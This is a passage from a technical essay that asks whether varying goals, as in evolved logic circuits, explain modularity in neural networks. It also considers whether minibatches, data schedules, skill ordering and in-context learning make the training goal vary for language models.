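This speedup is easy to overrate, because the slow part of the search under a fixed goal comes after the outputs are already almost perfect and only lowers the cost. A matrix that only had to give the right outputs for $G_1$ would get there quickly with or without $G_2$. In the circuits, by contrast, varying goals shortened the time to the first perfect solution. Kashtan and colleagues acknowledge that their model lacks the many plateaus and local maxima that make a fixed goal hard to reach in more complex systems, and they expect these to increase the advantage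 of varying goals. So the model explains how varying goals can speed up a search along a ridge, which may be only part of what sped up the circuits.

### When the average gives something else

Everything so far depends on one matrix being able to satisfy both goals. Kashtan and colleagues also tried pairs of unrelated goals in three dimensions. The correct first rows for each goal form a line, and two lines in three-dimensional space rarely meet. In one example, two of the four conditions on the first row together require its first entry to be about 0.31, while the other two require it to be 0.5. Switching between such goals makes the matrix stay near where the lines come closest, which is a poor solution to both. An average of the two fitnesses has its maximum in the same region.

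In an intermediate case, the goals share a modular structure but need slightly different modules. Kashtan and colleagues alternated between a goal that required the first output to equal the first input and one that required it to be 1.1 times the first input. The evolving matrix became modular and then moved back and forth between two similar modular matrices, provided that each goal lasted long enough for the matrix to cover the small distance between them. Of the linear model's cases, this one most resembles the circuits that rewired two connections at every switch. Here, switching goals is not equivalent to averaging them, because the averaged fitness has only one maximum, so a matrix that climbs it settles on a compromise and stops moving.

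Even a perfect shared solution may not be modular. Suppose that $G_1$ stays as it was and that the second goal becomes

$$G_2':\ (1,-1)\mapsto(2,-1)$$

Each goal on its own has a diagonal solution. The identity satisfies $G_1$, and doubling the identity's first entry gives a matrix that satisfies $G_2'$. But no diagonal matrix satisfies both, because the first entry would have to be 1 and 2 at once. The only shared solution is

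$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&-0.5\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix makes the first output depend on the second input. The mixture converges to it exactly as fast as it converged to the identity, because the convergence rates depend only on the inputs and the cost, and the inputs haven't changed. Unrelated goals that happen to share a non-modular solution also speed up evolution, but they produce a non-modular matrix. Kashtan and colleagues describe such cases and suggest that they may explain why random goals sometimes gave a mild speedup in the earlier simulations.

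The averaged problem is linear regression with a small penalty on large coefficients. Regression gives an input a coefficient of zero if the output doesn't depend on it, as long as the data separate that input's effect from the effects of the others. $G_1$ alone doesn't separate them, since its two inputs are always equal, but $G_2$ adds a case where they differ. Kashtan and colleagues make the general point that the blocks of the evolved matrix match the blocks in the correlations between the goals' inputs and outputs. A single fixed goal with N independent inputs would therefore also produce a modular matrix if the relation between its inputs and outputs was modular.

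That makes it hard to accept their further suggestion that the modular matrix prevails because it can adapt when the goal changes. This may be right when the modules differ slightly between goals, but the identity matrix satisfies $G_1$ and $G_2$ equally well, so it has nothing to adapt after a switch. The linear model therefore produces modules even though networks that are easy to change have no advantage in it, and the argument from selection seemed to require that advantage.

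### Goals that contradict each other

Kashtan and colleagues also note as a limitation that their linear system can solve the varying goals when it receives them all simultaneously, which they consider impossible for nonlinear systems. But this probably depends on whether the goals require different outputs for the same input, rather than on whether the system is linear. A nonlinear network could easily satisfy $G_1$ and $G_2$ together, since they concern different inputs. A linear system would fail if one goal required (1, 1) to give (1, 1) while another required the same input to give (2, 2). It would do best on average with outputs of about 1.5, which are wrong for both goals.

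The goals of the 2005 circuits conflict in just this way. What an unswitched version of those goals would reward is not a published result, but it follows from the logic. Write a for X XOR Y and b for Z XOR W. The sixteen possible inputs fall into four equal groups:

| a | b | Number of inputs | Output for a AND b | Output for a OR b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
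| 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a circuit has to meet each of two goals half the time, and its input doesn't indicate which goal applies. It can always be right on the eight inputs where the goals agree, but on the other eight it is right half the time, whatever it outputs. The best possible score is therefore 75 per cent.

The output on the eight disputed inputs doesn't affect the score, so $2^8 = 256$ different functions achieve that score. They include a AND b, a OR b, and a alone, which is X XOR Y and ignores Z and W. A circuit for a alone needs only four gates, while the evolved circuits need ten or eleven, so any pressure towards small circuits would favour it over the full solutions. A fixed average of the two goals therefore removes the incentive to compute the second XOR, whereas switching between the goals produced a module for each XOR.

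A language model outputs probabilities, and this changes the result a good deal. Under the cross-entropy loss, the best predicted probability of a 1 is (a + b)/2, which is 0 when a and b are both 0, 1 when they are both 1, and ½ when they differ. A network needs both XORs to compute this, and its average loss would be about 0.35. A network that computed only the first XOR would do best to predict ¾ when a is 1 and ¼ when a is 0, for an average loss of about 0.56. A network trained on the mixture would therefore gain from computing both subtasks, even without knowing which goal is in force. It would still be uncertain about half of its answers, and a part that switches between AND and OR would not reduce its loss.

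### The same circuit with a goal cue

The contradiction disappears if the circuit receives a fifth input that indicates the goal. Let c be 0 when the goal is AND and 1 when it is OR. The two goals then become one function:

$$f(X,Y,Z,W,c)=\text{majority}(X\text{ XOR }Y,\;Z\text{ XOR }W,\;c)$$

If c is 0, both XORs must be 1 to make a majority, so the output is their AND. If c is 1, one of them is enough, so the output is their OR. The correct output for each of the 32 possible inputs never changes, so one fixed circuit can get every input right.

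Would evolution towards this fixed function produce modules? A modular circuit for it exists, with eight NAND gates for the two XORs and six for the majority, fourteen in total. The circuit evolved in 2005 needed only eleven because it was rewired when the goal changed, instead of using a cue and extra gates.

But perfect tangled circuits exist as well. One can build one from any tangled circuit for the original AND goal, using the fact that a OR b is the opposite of (NOT a) AND (NOT b). Writing $g$ for what the tangled circuit computes, we have

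$$f=g(X\text{ XOR }c,\;Y,\;Z\text{ XOR }c,\;W)\text{ XOR }c$$

When c is 0, the three added XORs have no effect and the circuit computes AND. When c is 1, they flip X, Z and the final output, and the circuit computes OR. The circuit in the middle can be the tangled ten-gate one that evolved under a fixed goal, and the cue does not require it to be split into modules.

This construction takes 22 gates, eight more than the modular one, so a strong enough pressure towards small circuits would select against it. There may be smaller tangled circuits, since the typical tangled circuit of 2005 was slightly smaller than the modular one, and the cued function is also a fixed goal. But the cued function is more demanding, because the same gates have to serve both AND and OR, and reusing the two XORs is an obvious way to save gates. It wouldn't be surprising if evolved circuits were somewhat more modular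 with the cue than without it, but still less modular than under switching.

Nobody appears to have published this experiment. In *Varying environments can speed up evolution*, Kashtan, Noor and Alon (2007) studied how goals that change over time affect the number of generations evolution needs, but they did not study cues. Engineers at NASA came closer when they evolved electronic circuits that perform one of several logic functions depending on a control voltage. The voltage is a goal cue, and the full table of functions is a fixed goal. Their work shows that evolution can find circuits that obey a cue, but they wanted a fast way to design such circuits, and the speeds they reported are not evidence about modules. A proper test would evolve the five-input function with the 2005 methods and compare the circuits' $Q_m$ with the earlier scores for fixed and alternating goals.

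*Facilitated Variation* provides some evidence on how circuits without a cue store information about the current goal. It describes "trigger" positions in genomes that evolved under MVG, where a small mutation greatly changes what one module does and has little effect on the others. The trigger serves as c, with one setting giving AND and the other giving OR. Mutation and selection have to reset it after every switch, so a genome that needs only a single small change has an advantage. With a cue, the circuit receives the goal through its input, so the genome stays the same and the advantage disappears. A language model is much more like the circuit with the cue, because it gets information about its task from the earlier text in the document.

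### What pooling throws away

Researchers in causal learning have another reason to keep environments separate, which applies even if the goals don't conflict. They think of data as the product of several mechanisms, such as how often something occurs and how it affects something else. In 2021, Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues proposed the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which says that when circumstances change, usually only a few of these mechanisms change. The switch from AND to OR is an example, because the XORs stay the same. A learner that can compare the data before and after such a change may discover where one mechanism ends and the next begins.

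Pooling the data can destroy this evidence. Two websites might contribute equal numbers of sentences to a collection. In one scenario, 80 per cent of the sentences on the first site have a plural subject, compared with 20 per cent on the second, and the verb agrees with the subject 90 per cent of the time on both. In another, half the subjects are plural on both sites, but the verb always agrees on the first site and agrees only 80 per cent of the time on the second. The sites differ in subject matter in the first scenario and in grammar in the second.

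When all the sentences in either scenario are shuffled together, half have plural subjects and 90 per cent of the verbs agree, whether the subject is singular or plural. The two collections have the same statistics, so no method of learning from isolated sentences could identify which mechanism varied. Labelling each sentence with its site would make it possible to tell.

Invariant risk minimisation, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses such labels during training. It looks for features from which the same predictor does best in every environment. Suppose that most photographs of cows show them on grass. A classifier trained on the pooled photographs may learn to recognise the grass. If the photographs come in several collections, and the link between cows and grass is stronger in some than in others, the method can reject grass as a feature and keep the shape of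 the animal. The mixture loss only adds up the errors, without comparing environments.

Pretraining keeps the sentences of each document together, though, which preserves some of the information that full shuffling would lose. In the scenario with one careless site, suppose the first ten verbs in a document all agree with their subjects. The probability that the document comes from the careless site falls from a half to about a tenth, and the chance of a mistake in the next sentence falls from 10 per cent to about 2. A single mistake would show for certain that the document comes from the careless site and raise the chance of another to 20 per cent. In the other scenario, the chance stays at 10 per cent whatever has come before. The two collections are therefore different prediction problems as long as the documents stay whole, and a network can lower its loss by estimating how careful a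 writer is separately from the topic.

If documents arrive in random order and without labels, the network can still learn that certain sentences belong together, but not which documents came from the same site or which was written first. The loss also doesn't reward a network for keeping its estimate of carefulness in a separate part, because a tangled network that predicted equally well would have the same loss.

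### Do the goals in text conflict?

Whether the linear model or the circuit without a cue is the better guide to language modelling depends on how much the goals in text conflict. They conflict to some extent, because the word "The" could begin a recipe or a court judgment, and the best next token is different in each. A network trained only on recipes would predict the first few words of a recipe better than one trained on everything.

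One can put a limit on this disadvantage. Suppose that documents come from several sources and that source k supplies a share $w_k$ of them. Let $p_k(x)$ be the probability that an ideal predictor for source k alone would give to a whole document x. The ideal predictor for the mixture gives it

$$p_{\text{mix}}(x)=\sum_j w_j\,p_j(x)\;\ge\;w_k\,p_k(x)$$

Taking logarithms shows that the mixture predictor's total loss on a document from source k exceeds the specialist's by at most $\log(1/w_k)$. For a source that supplies one document in a hundred, the limit is about 4.6 in total, or less than 0.005 per token in a thousand-token document. This assumes that the predictor can take in the whole document and that the network is large enough to come near the ideal, and neither is exactly true. Still, the conflict between kinds of text is small on average, and most of it occurs near the beginnings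 of documents.

The linear model is therefore the better guide to which function a network learns. One function can serve nearly all the goals in mixed text, so a fixed loss can supply the information that switching goals supplied in the model. Broad text makes it possible to distinguish subtasks that narrow text would leave ambiguous, just as $G_2$ showed which input each output depended on.

In the linear model, a modular relation between inputs and outputs requires modular wiring, because each entry of A is both a connection and a complete description of how one output depends on one input. Adding a second layer removes this requirement, since the tangled pair of matrices whose product is the identity also satisfies $G_1$ and $G_2$ perfectly. The NAND circuits also have several layers, and a perfect circuit for a fixed function can be modular or not. The two models give different answers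 about a fixed loss for this reason and because the NAND circuits' goals conflict. In a deep network, the mixture can determine what the network computes without determining how it divides up the work, and the averaged loss does not favor a division that would be easy to change. Switching can favor such a division, but only if each goal stays in force long enough for the network to move towards it.

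## Do minibatches and data schedules make the goal vary during training?

In the 2005 circuit experiments, the goal changed every 20 generations, and populations took about five generations to readapt. A language model trains on a new minibatch at every step, so if each minibatch counts as a goal, the goal changes at every step. The comparison with modularly varying goals then depends on how much the minibatches differ and how much a single update can change the network.

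One training step changes the network very little. *Data Darwinism Part I* (2026) reports training several models with three or seven billion weights at a learning rate of 0.0003 for almost the whole run. With an optimiser like Adam, a weight usually changes by no more than the learning rate at each step. A weight of 0.02, a common size at the start of training, would need nearly 70 steps in the same direction to double. A network might adapt to a new kind of text with smaller changes than that, but probably not in one step.

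Goals can also change too slowly. In the linear model, Kashtan and colleagues found that the speedup disappeared once each goal lasted longer than about 1/ε, the convergence time under a fixed goal. With such long intervals, the matrix evolves as if the goal never changed.

### What one batch contains

In the last stage of the schedule in *Data Darwinism Part I*, each batch had 4,096 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or nearly 17 million tokens. Suppose that a task occurs in a share p of all sequences and that the program draws the B sequences of a batch independently. The number of sequences with the task is then typically

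$$Bp\pm\sqrt{Bp(1-p)}$$

and the probability that the batch has none is $(1-p)^B$, or about $e^{-Bp}$. For B = 4,096 this gives:

| Share of sequences | Average number in a batch | Typical deviation | Batches without the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 41 | 6 | almost none |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.1 | 2.0 | 1.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 66% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 96% |

Each gradient step therefore averages over the common tasks, while rare tasks appear in only some batches. The shares of broad types of text vary least. Code made up 11.2 per cent of the mixture, or about 459 sequences per batch, with a standard deviation of about 20. Its share stays between roughly 10 and 12 per cent in 95 batches out of 100. By contrast, when the circuits' goal switched, the share of AND fell from 100 per cent to zero.

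These small differences average out over the many steps a network needs to adapt. In a hundred batches, a task with a 1 per cent share appears about 4,096 times, give or take 64. A task with a share of 1 in 10,000 appears about 41 times, so its count over a hundred batches varies proportionally as much as the more common task's count does in a single batch.

Much rarer tasks are absent for long periods. A task that occurs in one sequence in ten million appears about once every 2,400 steps. Even then, it supplies only one of the 4,096 sequences in the batch, and the other 4,095 push the weights in much the same direction as before. A rare task is therefore never the only goal, unlike AND, which was the only goal between switches.

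Smaller batches vary more. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a late training stage with sequences of 65,536 tokens, in which the batch was reduced from 2,048 sequences to 128 to keep the number of tokens per step constant. At that size, a task that occurs in 1 per cent of sequences is missing from 28 per cent of batches, but nearly everything else in the batch stays the same.

The AI Safety Camp team asked whether stochastic gradient descent might effectively vary the goal. It does, but only very slightly. The variation could even be modular, since each batch involves many of the same subtasks in slightly different proportions.

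### Does the order of the batches matter?

Small differences between batches could still add up over hundreds of thousands of steps. One can calculate their effect by following two successive steps. Let the first minibatch have the loss $L_1$ and the second $L_2$, with gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ at the starting weights θ. Let $H_1$ and $H_2$ be the matrices of second derivatives, which describe how each gradient changes as the weights move. The first step leads to $\theta-\eta g_1$. At that point the gradient of $L_2$ is no longer $g_2$ but approximately $g_2-\eta H_2g_1$, so after the second step the weights are

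$$\theta-\eta(g_1+g_2)+\eta^2H_2g_1$$

apart from terms of order η³. In the opposite order, the last term is $\eta^2H_1g_2$. By the product rule, $H_1g_2+H_2g_1$ is the gradient of the inner product $g_1\cdot g_2$, so the average over both orders is

$$\theta-\eta(g_1+g_2)+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla(g_1\cdot g_2)$$

This calculation comes from *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018), which applies it to minibatches of the same task. The algebra doesn't require the minibatches to share a task, so the calculation also holds for two different tasks.

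The extra term moves the weights towards values that make $g_1\cdot g_2$ larger. This inner product is positive if a step that improves one task also improves the other, negative if it makes the other worse, and zero if the tasks use entirely separate weights. The term can therefore push two conflicting tasks to use separate weights, but shared weights that serve both tasks make the inner product larger still.

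Sharing of this kind needn't produce modules. In a neural version of the AND and OR goals, both goals would need both XORs, so their gradients could agree on the weights that compute the XORs. The gradients could agree in this way whether each XOR had its own units or the two XORs shared units.

Two steps on the average of $L_1$ and $L_2$ also have a second-order term, and a fair comparison has to subtract it. The difference between alternating and averaging is then

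$$-\frac{\eta^2}{8}\nabla\lVert g_1-g_2\rVert^2$$

Alternating thus favours weights at which the two gradients are similar. In pretraining, both minibatches come from the same mixture, so $g_1-g_2$ is only sampling noise. Its average squared size is inversely proportional to the batch size, which makes it 4,096 times smaller with 4,096 sequences than with one. The order effect in pretraining is therefore weak, and it doesn't specifically favour modules.

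The second-order term grows relative to the ordinary gradient when several steps in a row use the same task. Nichol and colleagues introduced Reptile, an algorithm that repeatedly picks a task, trains on it for k steps and moves the starting weights part of the way towards the result. With k = 1, this is stochastic gradient descent on the average loss. For larger k, the ratio of the second-order term to the ordinary gradient is proportional to η(k − 1), where η is the learning rate for the k steps.

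They illustrated the difference with a network that had to learn sine waves of random height and phase. The waves average to zero, so a network trained on the average loss does best by outputting zero everywhere and learns nothing useful about waves. A network trained with Reptile also began with outputs near zero, but after 32 gradient steps on ten points of a new wave, it could reproduce the whole curve.

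The argument from selection did not explain how gradient descent on a single network could favour networks that are easy to change. Reptile shows that it can, at least when training takes several steps on each task before switching. But a network can be easy to change without having modules, and the sine-wave experiment did not test for modules. Ordinary pretraining also corresponds to taking one step per task (k = 1), where the advantage disappears.

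### Training in blocks

*Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units* (Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) looked directly for modules in networks whose task switched slowly. Two tasks alternated in blocks, and the network received no cue indicating the current task. Each task was a fixed matrix that turned 20 random input numbers into 10 outputs. The two matrices required unrelated outputs for the same input, so the tasks contradicted each other much as AND and OR do.

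The network had two weight matrices, each multiplied by a single number, its gate:

$$y=c_1W_1x+c_2W_2x$$

If $W_1$ matches one task and $W_2$ the other, the network can switch tasks by changing only the gates $c_1$ and $c_2$. But it can also leave both gates at ½ and change both matrices each time the task changes.

The main experiment had 20 blocks of 1,000 small steps each. The gates learned about 40 times as fast as the matrices, and a penalty discouraged negative gates and kept their sum near 1. In each of the first few blocks, the network relearned both matrices and reached a low loss only near the end. Then each matrix came to handle one task, the network switched tasks by changing the gates, and it adapted faster and faster.

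A control network was trained on the same blocks, but without the penalty and with gates that learned as slowly as the matrices. It kept changing both matrices and never specialised, a pattern Sandbrink and colleagues call "forgetful". Slow switching was therefore not enough for gradient descent to produce modules, even in a network whose two gated matrices could have served as modules.

Block length mattered too. When Sandbrink and colleagues varied it and kept the total training time constant, longer blocks led to more specialisation. This is surprising, because one might expect each block to undo whatever the previous one did. For very short blocks it does, to a first approximation. What remains after a pair of blocks grows with the square of the block length τ. A run of total length T has T/τ blocks, so the total specialisation is proportional to

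$$\frac{T}{\tau}\,\tau^2=T\tau$$

Early in training, when blocks are much shorter than the time the gates need to adapt, halving the block length roughly halves the specialisation, which approaches zero as blocks get shorter. Pretraining's blocks are this short because each batch lasts only one step, and successive batches are also nearly identical.

An ordinary two-layer linear network without built-in gates also specialised if its second layer learned six times as fast as the first and had a penalty like the one on the gates. Without the penalty, it remained forgetful. Pretraining doesn't normally include such a penalty or such a large difference in speed between neighbouring layers. The difference in speed may matter less in a large network, though. The error signal for a gate adds up contributions from its whole matrix, so in tasks with many dimensions the gate changes faster than the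 matrix even at the same learning rate.

These tasks had no parts in common, so the modules corresponded to whole tasks. In an experiment closer to MVG, Sandbrink and colleagues made three tasks by adding the matrices A, B and C in pairs: A + B, A + C and B + C. Any two of these tasks share one matrix. Over 50 blocks, a network with three gated matrices learned to represent A, B and C separately, although it never trained on any of them alone. Gradient descent can therefore find shared subtasks when goals vary slowly and modularly. But the experimenters had built the network with the right number of compartments. In a version with four compartments and two tasks, the network also used the spare compartments until the experimenters added a penalty on large weights.

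Slow switching usually causes forgetting. Networks generally do better when tasks are interleaved, and Sandbrink and colleagues believe theirs is the first simple neural network model to benefit from long blocks. In a typical example, *Interleaved Multitask Learning with Energy Modulated Learning Progress* (2025) compares a network that alternated between three tasks, Push, Hit and Stack, with one that finished each task before starting the next. The second network lost much of its performance on the earlier tasks and did worse than the interleaved network in all six possible task orders.

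*Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (2026) reports the same problem in a much larger model that takes both images and text. When supervised training moved from one task to a second, the model quickly got worse at the first. Training on both together largely prevented this. A model trained by reinforcement learning on one task and then the other kept both abilities, apart from some trouble with the answer format, but it could not transfer them to a new task that combined elements of the two.

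Shuffling the data prevents most of this forgetting in a language model. Modules helped the evolved circuits when part of the network had to change while the rest stayed useful, and shuffling also removes that situation.

### Planned changes of data

Developers do make some slow changes to the data. They often follow the main stage of pretraining with a shorter one, called mid-training, that has more mathematics, code and carefully selected text. Annealing, a final stretch in which the learning rate falls towards zero, often uses selected text as well. For example, *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a main mixture of 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by 100 billion tokens of mid-training data and 50 or 100 billion tokens with many long documents. The main mixture makes up about 97 per cent of this text.

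These stages last long enough for the network to adapt. Mid-training in *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?* (2026) took about 3,200 steps with a constant batch size of 4,096. *Closing the Loop* (2026) trained looped language models, which apply the same layers repeatedly, for 100,000 steps on mostly web text and then for 47,684 steps on instruction-response pairs. *KletterMix* (2026) took a version of Olmo 3 already trained for 1,413,814 steps and annealed it with varying amounts of German text for only 5,723 more.

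But a run has only one or two such changes, and the schedule doesn't return to the earlier mixture. A single switch near the end of training can show whether a network is easy to change, as it did when Clune's group switched the retina task once, but it comes too late to have made the network that way. Developers who prepare several sets of data don't necessarily alternate between them. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), for example, trained two copies of the model separately on different sets of 100 billion tokens and then merged the copies.

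The changes are modular only in a loose sense. In mid-training, *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* gave half of the total weight to the old pretraining mixture and half to a new corpus, so most subtasks remained necessary and some became more frequent. This changes the proportions of the mixture loss without requiring the network to replace anything it has learned. The earlier text in each document still acts as a goal cue, so the same function can work before and after the change.

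*Closing the Loop* describes a sharper change. In the second stage, the loss applied only to the responses, so predicting the instructions no longer reduced it. In the linear model, removing one of two goals let the stray connections grow back. If networks with many layers behave the same way, a change like this might even reduce modularity.

### Skills that finish one after another

The gradient changes during training even if the data mixture doesn't. Under the cross-entropy loss, the error signal at the output for the correct token is 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gave that token. If p is 0.99, the signal is 0.01, and if p is 0.5, the signal is 50 times as large. A skill the network has mastered therefore contributes almost nothing to the gradient, even though text that needs it keeps appearing.

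In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to compute two XORs, one of which counted ten times as much in the loss as the other. The task with less weight took only about twice as long to learn, not ten times as long as one might expect, and most of its progress came after the network had finished learning the other task. They call this the Domino effect.

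To explain the Domino effect, they used a simplified model in which each skill corresponds to a direction in the space of weights, and the skill level is how far the network has moved in that direction. Almost every weight contributes to every skill. If the optimiser uses only the sign of each weight's gradient, the more frequent skill determines that sign for almost every weight, and the rarer skill makes little progress until the first skill's gradient has nearly vanished. Plain gradient descent didn't produce the Domino effect in this model, because each skill progressed at its own rate. Adam's behaviour was between that of these two optimisers.

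The explanation depends on the skills sharing weights. In an example with four skills of very unequal importance, the sign-based optimiser learned them one after another when every skill involved all four weights, but at the same pace when each skill had its own weight.

Liu and colleagues also worked out how much separating the skills could shorten training. If all D weights are used to learn one skill at a time, each skill takes time proportional to $1/\sqrt{D}$, and n skills take $n/\sqrt{D}$. If each skill has its own D/n weights, each takes $\sqrt{n/D}$, but all the skills are learned at once. The total time therefore falls by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, which is 10 for a hundred skills.

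Separate weights have an advantage with optimisers of this kind, unlike in the linear network trained by plain gradient descent. But the weights in this calculation are separate from the start, so it shows that a modular network would learn faster, not that training would make a non-modular network modular.

Skills can also finish in sequence because one depends on another. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues gave three tasks equal weight:

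$$y_1=x_1\text{ XOR }x_2,\qquad y_2=x_3\text{ XOR }x_4,\qquad y_3=y_1\text{ XOR }y_2$$

The network used all 10,000 training examples at every step, so there was no sampling noise. It made rapid progress on the third task only after it had learned the other two. When the third task used four different inputs, $x_5$ to $x_8$, the network took much longer to learn it. The network had apparently reused the first two XORs in some form for the original third task, although the learning curves don't show whether it computed them in separate parts.

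This is the most modular variation that arises within ordinary training. The gradient comes mainly from two subtasks at first and later from a combination of them, much as the circuits kept their XORs while the goal changed. When skills are independent and only their frequency determines the order in which they are learned, the variation isn't modular in this sense, because later skills don't use earlier ones.

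Even in the dependent case, the old goals remain in the loss. If learning $y_3$ damages the part that computes $y_1$, the error on $y_1$ rises, and training on that error repairs the damage. The evolved circuits had no such protection, because a goal had no effect on fitness while it was inactive. The sequence also happens only once. A network that has learned $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ never has to give up one combination for another, so the order of learning creates no pressure to be easy to rewire.

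## Can the context window supply the changing goal?

The comparison with modularly varying goals looks strongest if the goal changes within the data rather than over the course of training. In a batch of 4,096 sequences, the network has to continue 4,096 different texts with the same weights, so each training step includes thousands of goals. The goal can even change within one text, as when a forum thread moves from an error message to a joke to a block of code. In nearly all cases, the earlier text provides a goal cue by showing, more or less clearly, what kind of continuation should follow.

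If the context window supplies the changing goal, it doesn't matter that one gradient step barely changes the weights. The network can adapt to a document by changing only its activations, the numbers its units compute for a particular input, which change with every token. The switching time is the length of a document or passage, and the adaptation time is the number of tokens the network needs to identify what kind of text it is processing.

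### Drawing a task, then a text

Suppose that every document begins with the random draw of a latent task z, the unobserved topic, format or procedure that governs how the document continues. The tokens then follow one by one, each depending on z and on the tokens before it. The probability of a whole document is

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\sum_z p(z)\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},z)$$

This has the same form as the mixture of sources described earlier, but z can be much more specific than a website, such as "a list of countries and their capitals". The network never observes z, so its best possible prediction is an average over tasks:

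$$p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{\le t})=\sum_z p(z\mid x_{\le t})\,p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{\le t},z)$$

Here $x_{\le t}$ is the text so far. The first factor is how probable each task is given that text, and the second is what an expert in that task would predict.

Corielli (2026), in *The Need for an External Observer*, uses an example with two tasks that is small enough to work out by hand. Every token is 0 or 1. In the alternating task, each token differs from the one before it, and in the random task, each token is a fair coin toss. If π is the probability of the alternating task given the text so far, the best estimate of the probability that the next token will differ from the last is

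$$\pi+\tfrac12(1-\pi)=\tfrac12(1+\pi)$$

Let both tasks be equally likely at the start. An alternation is certain under one task and has a probability of ½ under the other, so each one doubles the odds of the alternating task. A repeated token rules it out. Corielli also lets the task switch within a text. The table compares a task that never switches with one that has a 10 per cent chance of switching at every token:

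| Alternations so far | π, fixed task | Next token differs, fixed task | π, switching task | Next token differs, switching task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

When the task can switch, π never rises above about 0.82, because there is always a chance that the task has just changed. A repeated token lowers π to 0.1, and three alternations bring it back above 0.5. This predictor readapts in about three tokens by changing only its running estimate of π, whereas the 2005 circuits took about five generations and had to rewire two connections.

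The loss rewards adapting this quickly. On an alternating text with a fixed task, the ideal predictor's total loss never exceeds 1 bit, however long the text is. A predictor that never adapted and always gave a probability of 0.75 would have a total loss of about 41.5 bits over a hundred alternations. Selection for networks that adapt quickly was essential to the evolutionary argument. The best point in favour of the comparison is that the succession of tokens provides this selection, which the succession of minibatches hardly does.

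A network gains from telling two tasks apart only if they call for different predictions of the next token. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) treats language models as evolving organisms and examines when next-token learning selects for representations that track the state of the world. In the example, a network that could not distinguish the alternating task from the random one would have a loss about 0.31 bits per token higher than a network that knew which task applied. If both tasks were fair coins with different names, the two networks would have the same loss.

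### How reliable is the cue?

Corielli proves that even an ideal predictor can be confidently wrong about the task. In the random task, all five tosses will alternate by luck one time in 32. The fixed-task predictor then gives another alternation a probability of 0.98, although the true probability is ½. Its uncertainty is about 0.11 bits instead of 1 bit. Corielli calls this difference a sufficiency gap. More training or a larger network can't close it, because the missing information isn't in the text.

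The predictor is still right on average, since 32 out of 33 texts that begin this way come from the alternating task. But earlier text is a weaker cue than the extra input that specified the goal for a logic circuit. Corielli also shows that a further signal, which identifies the task correctly with probability γ, would correct the mistake only if γ is greater than π, which is about 0.97 here. The predictor must also have learned what the signal means.

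Corielli relates the problem to ergodicity, the property that one long enough sample has the same frequencies as the whole process. Documents with fixed tasks lack this property, because even an endless recipe would never show how common court judgments are. The proof doesn't need this, but Corielli argues that mixed archives make the gap more dangerous, because they contain many local patterns that a model can confuse.

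A limited context window can also cut off the cue. *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (2026) calculates what a predictor loses by using only the last M tokens of text generated by a latent process. For sources with a memory of N steps, the error shrinks at the rate $\alpha^{\lfloor M/N\rfloor}$, where α depends on how quickly the influence of the process's past fades. If α is 0.8 and N is 1, a window of 20 tokens reduces this factor to about 1 per cent. This decay doesn't apply to a task that stays the same throughout a document, so a title thousands of tokens back may still matter.

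### Learning in two loops

Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI described pretraining as two nested loops in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. In the outer loop, gradient descent changes the weights over many sequences. In the inner loop, which they called in-context learning, the model picks up a task from the text in its context while the weights stay fixed. They illustrated the inner loop with sequences that each repeat one subtask, such as adding numbers or correcting misspelt words, but cautioned that real pretraining text need not look like this. They left open whether the model learns new tasks in the inner loop or recognises tasks from pretraining.

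In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), Sang Michael Xie and colleagues argued that in-context learning is a form of recognition. In their account, a latent concept governs each pretraining document, and the network has to infer that concept to continue the document coherently. A prompt that lists famous people with their nationalities gives evidence for one such concept, so the network supplies a nationality for the next name. But the examples in such a prompt are unrelated to one another, unlike the parts of an ordinary document. Xie and colleagues proved that the predictions can still become correct as the number of examples grows, provided that the examples distinguish the right concept from the others clearly enough.

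They also built a small artificial dataset from a mixture of random processes, each representing one concept. Both transformers and an older type of recurrent network learned in context after training on it. When the pretraining data contained only one concept, in-context learning failed. In this experiment, a fixed loss produced the ability to adapt only when the concept varied across documents.

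*I Predict Therefore I Am* assumes that discrete latent concepts generate the text, and derives that the representations learned by next-token prediction approximate the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities given the text so far. Such a network would hold something like π for every concept, but it could spread each of these numbers over many units. Any invertible linear mixture of the numbers contains the same information, and the next layer can separate them again, as the second matrix did in the tangled linear network. Being able to read an estimate from a network therefore doesn't show that a module computes it.

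### What documents reveal that isolated examples don't

A latent task may itself have several parts that vary independently, and a network could then track each one separately. Guo, Tóth and colleagues (2022), in *Causal de Finetti*, show when data have such parts. They start from exchangeability: a sequence is exchangeable if putting its items in a different order never changes its probability. Tosses of a coin with an unknown bias are exchangeable but not independent, because the early tosses carry information about the later ones. The probabilist Bruno de Finetti proved that any infinite exchangeable sequence of zeros and ones is a mixture of independent sequences:

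$$P(x_1,\dots,x_N)=\int\prod_{n=1}^{N}p(x_n\mid\theta)\,d\mu(\theta)$$

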